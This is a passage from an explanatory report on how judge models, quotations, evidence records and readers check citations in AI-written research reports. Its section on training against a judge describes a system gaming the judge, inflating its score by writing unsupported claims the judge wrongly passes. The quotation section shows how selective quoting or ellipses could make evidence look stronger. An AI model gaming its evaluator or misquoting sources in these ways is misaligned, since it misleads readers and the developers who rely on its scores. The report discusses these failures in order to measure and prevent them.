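VeriScore and FIRE, which use the split-and-check procedure or a variant of it, judge claims from short search extracts and often reject those that the extracts don't mention. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team turned into a checker, accepted nearly every claim that was on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own program, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and asks follow-up questions about each document. It costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten would reduce the cost of that report to $42 but also lower accuracy.

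The comparison somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had revised their verdicts in response to arguments from programs that included two versions of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can adapt a test to the programs that helped build it, and they plan further expert audits.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined ScholarQA-CS2, a test in which a judge model scores reports on computer science. Five experts ranked reports by overall quality. Two experts agreed on which of two reports was better, or that the reports were tied, 55.0% of the time, and the judge's scores agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time. The judge does nearly as well as a person by this measure mainly because the experts agree so little with one another.

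People prefer reports for many reasons, so overall preference is also a poor test of a citation check. Hwang and colleagues therefore had experts and the judge assess the citations for the same claims. The judge agreed with the experts 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether each citation was relevant to it. The judge tended to be more lenient than the experts.

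Experts who had written the question, on a topic they knew in depth, agreed with the judge about support 53% of the time, compared with 63% for experts assessing questions only close to their field. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. With only 75 and 60 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

### Whether judges can reason defeasibly

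A judge that accepts more than deductive entailment has to detect when further information cancels an inference. Rudinger and colleagues turned this into a test in 2020, in which a model classifies new information as strengthening or weakening a hypothesis. In an example from *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024), a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike. The new information is that the ball falls into the gutter first. Srikanth and colleagues found that models' answers could change when only the wording of the new information changed.

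The 2020 task tests only the direction of the change. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) also tests whether models change their conclusion. Its software generates conversations about invented things, so that a model can't answer from memory, and uses formal rules to work out the correct answer at each turn. In a simplified example, kitylus normally glow and Atool is a kitylu, so Atool presumably glows. A later turn adds that Atool belongs to a kind that doesn't glow. The model then has to answer whether Atool glows and whether the new fact strengthened or weakened the earlier conclusion that it does.

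Nearly all of the nine models answered correctly much more often after a confirming fact than after a defeating one. In conversations about default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its earlier conclusion, but revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time when a new fact defeated that conclusion. GPT-5-mini identified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but changed its answer for only 20.3% of them.

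Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate with confirming facts than with defeating ones, but the gap shrank to one point when it could reason at length before answering. Reasoning can't fully solve the problem, however, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still did very badly with default rules. It showed almost no such bias with facts about categories and their subcategories. These models are no longer current, and Sadhu and colleagues did not test people for comparison.

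A citation checker usually receives all its evidence at once, whereas these models had already committed to an answer when the new fact arrived. The results are therefore most relevant to checkers that read one page at a time and update their verdict as they go. Such a checker might conclude from A's turnover figures that the shorter week worked, then identify the missing control group as a weakness and still pass the claim. A developer could reduce the risk by having a fresh model give the final verdict from all the evidence, though Sadhu and colleagues did not test this.

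### Correcting a reported support rate

Even a judge with known errors can give a usable average. A false positive is an unsupported claim that the judge passes, and a false negative is a supported claim that it rejects. Two of the small models in Hobbs and Hinson's test each passed about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. Their false-negative rate was therefore 11% and their false-positive rate 33%. Suppose such a judge checks 1,000 claims, of which half have support:

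| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 445 | 55 | 500 |
| Unsupported | 165 | 335 | 500 |
| Total | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

The judge marks 61% of claims as supported when 50% are. More than a quarter of the claims it passes (165 of 610) have no support.

The direction of the error depends on the share of a system's claims that have support. If 90% had support, the same judge would report 83%. At 75%, the two kinds of error would cancel out. The judge therefore underrates systems above 75% and overrates those below it, which shrinks a true gap of 40 points between two systems to 22.

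Anyone who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

> true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Here the formula gives (0.61 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33 − 0.11) = 0.28 / 0.56, or 50%. Epidemiologists also use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The corrected rate is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are accurate. In this example, the corrected rate would be 56% if the true false-positive rate were 25%, and 43% if it were 40%. Division also magnifies any error in the reported rate, here by a factor of 1.8. For a judge with a balanced accuracy of 60%, like the leading systems on ExpertQA, the factor is five because the denominator is only 0.2. For this reason, Agnoli and colleagues' corrected figure for health claims in Google's AI Overviews had a wide margin of error.

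Error rates from one kind of text may not hold for another, as the gap between REVEAL and ExpertQA suggests. A safer method is to have people check two random samples from the same study, one of claims the judge passed and one of claims it rejected. In the example, they would find support for about 73% of the passed claims and 14% of the rejected ones. Weighting these by the shares of claims the judge passed and rejected (0.61 × 0.73 + 0.39 × 0.14) again gives 50%. This estimate still relies on the people being right, and the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study were often wrong.

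This kind of correction fixes the average but can't identify which 165 claims the judge passed by mistake, so it doesn't help a reader who relies on one particular claim.

### Training against a judge

Developers also use judges to train the systems that write the answers. The judge scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the system also learns from the judge's mistakes. If a judge passes a third of unsupported claims, a system can raise its score either by citing better sources or by writing more of the unsupported claims that this judge passes. For example, it could write sentences whose parts each pass the check but which are unsupported as a whole.

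Direct evidence on citations is scarce. Leung and colleagues cite 2026 work by Mahmoud and colleagues on training with written scoring criteria, in which weak judges produced gains that disappeared when a panel of stronger judges scored the same systems. They also cite an older, contrasting result that strong models can improve under a weaker model's supervision if that supervision is right often enough. Neither result concerns citations in research reports.

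Training with two judges that have the same overall score can also produce different habits. A judge that wrongly passes many claims rewards overstatement, while one that wrongly rejects many trains a system to copy its sources closely and draw no conclusions. Leung and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind between judges with similar F1 scores, and recommend measuring both error rates before using a judge for training. A developer can then score the trained system with a different judge and have people check a sample. If only the training judge's score has risen, the system has probably just learned to score well with that judge. The second judge needs to make different mistakes from the first, and choosing another company's model may not be enough, given the 115 identical errors by Qwen and Gemma.

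## Quotations, evidence records and checking by readers

Correcting for a judge's errors gives a better estimate of how many claims in a report have support, but someone about to act on one claim still has to check its evidence. How long this takes depends partly on how the system presents its answer. If it only links to a long medical guideline, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. The system can instead print that sentence beside the claim, or keep a record of how each claim relates to its evidence.

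### Verbatim quotation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether models can support medical answers with exact quotations. They had a model write 222 questions from four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Some questions asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to discuss a treatment with a patient. For each question, all fourteen models tested received the same guideline sections. They had to answer in two or three sentences and follow each claim with a short passage copied from a section.

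Each claim then went through four tests in turn:

1. **Covered:** a citation follows the claim.
2. **Verbatim:** at least one of the claim's quotations appears in the cited section. Software checks this, ignoring differences in formatting and allowing an ellipsis in the middle.
3. **Partly supported:** a judge model, which sees only the question, the claim and the quotations, finds support for at least some of the claim.
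4. **Fully supported:** the judge finds support for every point in the claim.

The table gives the share of each model's claims that remained after each test, for eight of the models.

| Model | Covered | Verbatim | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
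| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Some small models struggled to copy text or place citations correctly. Only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guideline. The larger models copied almost perfectly, but most of their claims failed the last test, so a genuine quotation is weak evidence that the whole claim has support.

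One claim in Opus's answers was that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin daily from the 12th week. The quotation recommended discussing the aspirin but didn't mention when to start. Opus made 401 claims that the accompanying quotations didn't fully support, and in 347 of them the problem was an added detail like this. Most of the others were worded more strongly than the quotation.

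Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims themselves and agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of them. The judge was stricter in every disagreement, so the true rates of full support may be somewhat higher. The results also vary between runs. Opus scored 43% in each of two repetitions.

### Better quotations from the same text

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had read. For each claim with an added detail, another model searched those sections for a passage that supported the detail, and software confirmed that the passage was genuine. This search found support for 316 of Opus's 345 partly supported claims of this kind. Counting these claims as supported raises Opus's score from 37.1% to 85.1%, and the same procedure raises GPT-5 mini's from 78.3% to 92.8%.

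The evidence was usually available, so much of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong quotation. The 85.1% may be a little high, because no second judge confirmed that the new passages supported the missing details. Finding a passage afterwards also doesn't show that Opus relied on it.

Opus also wrote longer sentences, which usually contain more details that need support. About half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length explains only part of the gap in support, because even among claims of fewer than 25 words, 59% of Opus's had full support, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's.

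The low scores were also partly due to the instructions, which asked for a "short" passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting every point in the claim, Opus's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5 mini's to 88.6%. The quotations became about a quarter longer on average.

These conditions were close to ideal because the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines and so knew that the guidelines contained the answers. Quotations from the open web would probably do worse.

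### What an exact quotation can hide

A quotation can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose source A contains the sentence "Turnover fell from 12% to 9% during the trial." This is evidence that turnover fell, but it looks like proof of S2, the stronger claim that the shorter week reduced turnover at the British firms, when the two are printed side by side.

The quotation may also leave out a caveat that follows it. If the next sentence in A is "We had no comparison group and cannot say why," omitting it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' test could not have noticed the omission, because it saw only the quotation. A system can also leave out whole results, by quoting the one favourable result from a study whose other results were poor.

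Writers often state a view in order to reject it. An article might begin, "Many managers believe that four-day weeks reduce turnover," and then argue that these managers are wrong. The last four words of that opening sentence match S3 exactly, so a system that quoted only those words would pass all four tests.

An ellipsis can even reverse the meaning. For example, the invented sentence "The shorter week did not, in any factory we studied, reduce turnover" could be quoted as "The shorter week did … reduce turnover." This would pass the software's check, which requires only that the pieces appear in the source in the same order. Zhang and colleagues don't report any model doing this, and most of the models used few ellipses or none.

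A quotation helps mainly by showing the reader where to look. A reader making an important decision should read the surrounding paragraphs and check the source's date, because an exact quotation from an outdated guideline can fully support bad advice.

### Records of claims and evidence

A quotation beside a claim has no room for the reasoning that connects them, or for a source that disagrees. Rasheed and colleagues propose that research systems store both in a record while they work. The record has three kinds of entry:

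- a source, with its address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval;
- a reasoning step, with the type of inference and the model that made it;
- a claim, with its wording and its place in the report.

Links between entries show that one supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. Each supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1. A record for S3, the claim that four-day weeks reduce turnover, might look like this:

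| Entry | Link | Linked entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source A: turnover fell at 20 UK software firms | supports | Step 1 (induction): the shorter week caused the fall |
| Step 1 | supports | Step 2 (induction): the effect holds in other workplaces |
| Step 2 | supports | S3 |
| Source C: news article about the trial | supports | S3 |
| Source B: no difference at 40 Spanish factories | contradicts | S3 |

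A reader can see at once that S3 rests on two inferences and that B disagrees. But the record makes C look like separate support, because none of the four links means "repeats". Developers would need to add a link with that meaning.

Rasheed and colleagues suggest four measures for judging such records:

> coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims
>
> soundness = citations whose source entails the claim / all citations
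>
> contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports / all conflicts between its sources
>
> audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

A system could score 100% for coverage by recording a path for every claim, however poor the reasoning. Even then, a strict judge would give the four-day-week answer only 25% for soundness. If the system found B but didn't report the conflict, it would score zero for contradiction transparency. But if it never found B, there would be no conflict among its sources to report, so readers can't tell what the search missed, even from a perfect record.

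The fourth measure, audit effort, matters most to readers because the record is meant to make checking a report much quicker than producing it. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating this effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim. The count could mislead, because one difficult statistical inference can take longer to check than ten simple ones. They argue for the design and illustrate it with an example, but do not report a trial that timed readers.

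One objection to keeping such records is that they make research slower and more expensive. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automated checks of the graph take milliseconds per claim, whereas experts needed hours to untangle the faulty efficiency claim by The AI Scientist. This is a good argument if the links are right, but a judge model would have to assign most of them, and it would make errors at the rates described in Section 9. A wrong link with a strength of 0.9 could reassure a reader more than no link at all.

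Rasheed and colleagues disagree with those who expect better models to make the records unnecessary. They argue that even when a conclusion drawn from dozens of papers is correct, readers still need to know which papers support which part. Ordinary activity logs don't provide this, because they list a system's searches and actions but not what it concluded from each source.

### Deciding what has support before writing

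A system can also build a simpler record before it writes. In *CAGE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models cite badly partly because they have to decide what to say and what to cite at the same time. With five documents, a claim can cite any of 31 combinations, so an answer with three claims has 29,791 possible sets of citations.

CAGE divides the work between two models. The first reads the question and five documents, lists the points the documents can support, and links each point to its documents. If it finds none, the system declines to answer. The second model turns each point into a sentence and takes the citations from the list. The table compares answers written by two models, with and without CAGE, on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers.

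| | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with CAGE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts without support | 38.0% | 7.2% | 40.9% | 5.8% |
| Answers with any unsupported fact | 62.7% | 15.5% | 83.5% | 18.9% |
| Correctness score (out of 100) | 66.2 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 65.3 |

Unsupported facts became much rarer, but the answers also became less correct. Correctness fell more on the specialists' questions in ExpertQA, where GPT-5.5's score dropped from 46.7 to 32.9. One reason is that the first model loses supporting evidence in about 15% of cases, and the second can't recover it. Another may be that a model working alone can add true facts from memory, which CAGE is designed to prevent. Such facts count as unsupported if they aren't backed by the five documents. Whether CAGE is worth using depends on whether the user needs a fuller answer or one they can trace.

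The links do more than filter out irrelevant documents. When Yan and colleagues removed the links but kept the same documents, one small model's overall score on ASQA fell from 69.9 to 52.6. This score averages correctness, citation quality and the decision whether to answer.

CAGE's list has no way to record contradictions. Given sources A, B and C, the first model could link S3 to A and C and discard B because it doesn't support S3. B would appear in the answer only if the model listed the Spanish result as a separate point.

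### How readers respond to citations

Making answers easier to check helps only if readers check them. In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Some saw the answers with references and others saw the same text without them. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and including an invalid reference made no significant difference.

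For the invalid versions of seven of the nine answers, the researchers replaced only one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one, so a person could open a link and still miss the bad one. They left the other two answers unchanged because Google's references for them already included invented ones. The increase in trust from references was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

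People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, so references encouraged some checking. But among everyone who saw AI answers, those who trusted the answers more tended to spend less time on them.

Li and Aral also tried colouring statements green if they matched other search results and orange if the evidence was conflicting or missing. The colours lowered trust, but people who saw them clicked less and spent less time on the answers. Showing readers known conflicts may therefore make them more cautious without leading them to investigate.

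Few people look at citations even when checking takes almost no effort. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), about 300 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, but more than those with none. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

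Moving the mouse over a citation displayed its web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and more than half of those who saw citations never did it. The share who read a cited page must have been lower. When people looked at random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as an answer without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Seeing the address may have been enough for them to recognize an irrelevant source, though people who looked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

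People click sources even less often in everyday searches. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. According to figures quoted in TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*, people clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1% of visits with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits and on 15% of visits without a summary.

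The summaries may not have caused all of that last difference. In a separate survey of Google results in late 2024, Li and Aral found AI summaries for 49% of searches phrased as questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website, and people looking for a website have to click to reach it. Many everyday searches concern trivial matters, and participants in the two experiments had nothing at stake. People may check more when a research report affects their health or money, but none of these studies measured that.

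### When checking is worth the time

Not checking can be reasonable. A check is worth making if

> chance that the claim is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and spending ten minutes with the source would reveal the error 80% of the time. The check is worthwhile if acting on the error would waste more than about an hour (10 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 62.5 minutes). If the answer includes a quotation that takes half a minute to read but reveals only half the errors, reading it is worthwhile if the error would waste more than five minutes (0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 5). These figures are invented, but they show how quotations can make many more claims worth checking, even if each check is less thorough.

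Checking all 50 claims in a report would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each. Readers with less time usually do better to check the claims that would change their decision if wrong than to check a small random sample. If ten of the 50 claims lack support, a random sample of five will miss all ten 31% of the time.

### Checking one important claim

Suppose the manager of a furniture factory is considering a four-day week, mainly to save on recruitment. A research answer contains S3, "Four-day weeks reduce turnover," and cites A and C. The manager could check it in six steps:

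1. **Write out the full claim.** S3 means that shortening the week causes fewer people to leave, and that this happens in workplaces generally, including furniture factories.
2. **Open the source and read around the relevant passage.** A reports a fall in turnover, but only at software firms, and its description of the methods reveals that there was no control group. If A had not mentioned turnover at all, the manager could have discarded the citation here.
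3. **Look for another explanation.** A weak job market could also explain the fall, so A gives S3 only limited support.
4. **Find out where each source got its information.** C only repeats A, so the two citations lead to one study.
5. **Search for the opposite result.** A search for "four-day week no effect on staff turnover" might find B, the controlled study of Spanish factories. Factories are also closer to the manager's own business than software firms are.
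6. **Rewrite the claim and decide on that basis.** "Turnover fell in one uncontrolled trial at software firms, but a controlled study of factories found no difference."

The manager may still want a four-day week for other reasons, but should not count on lower recruitment costs to pay for it.
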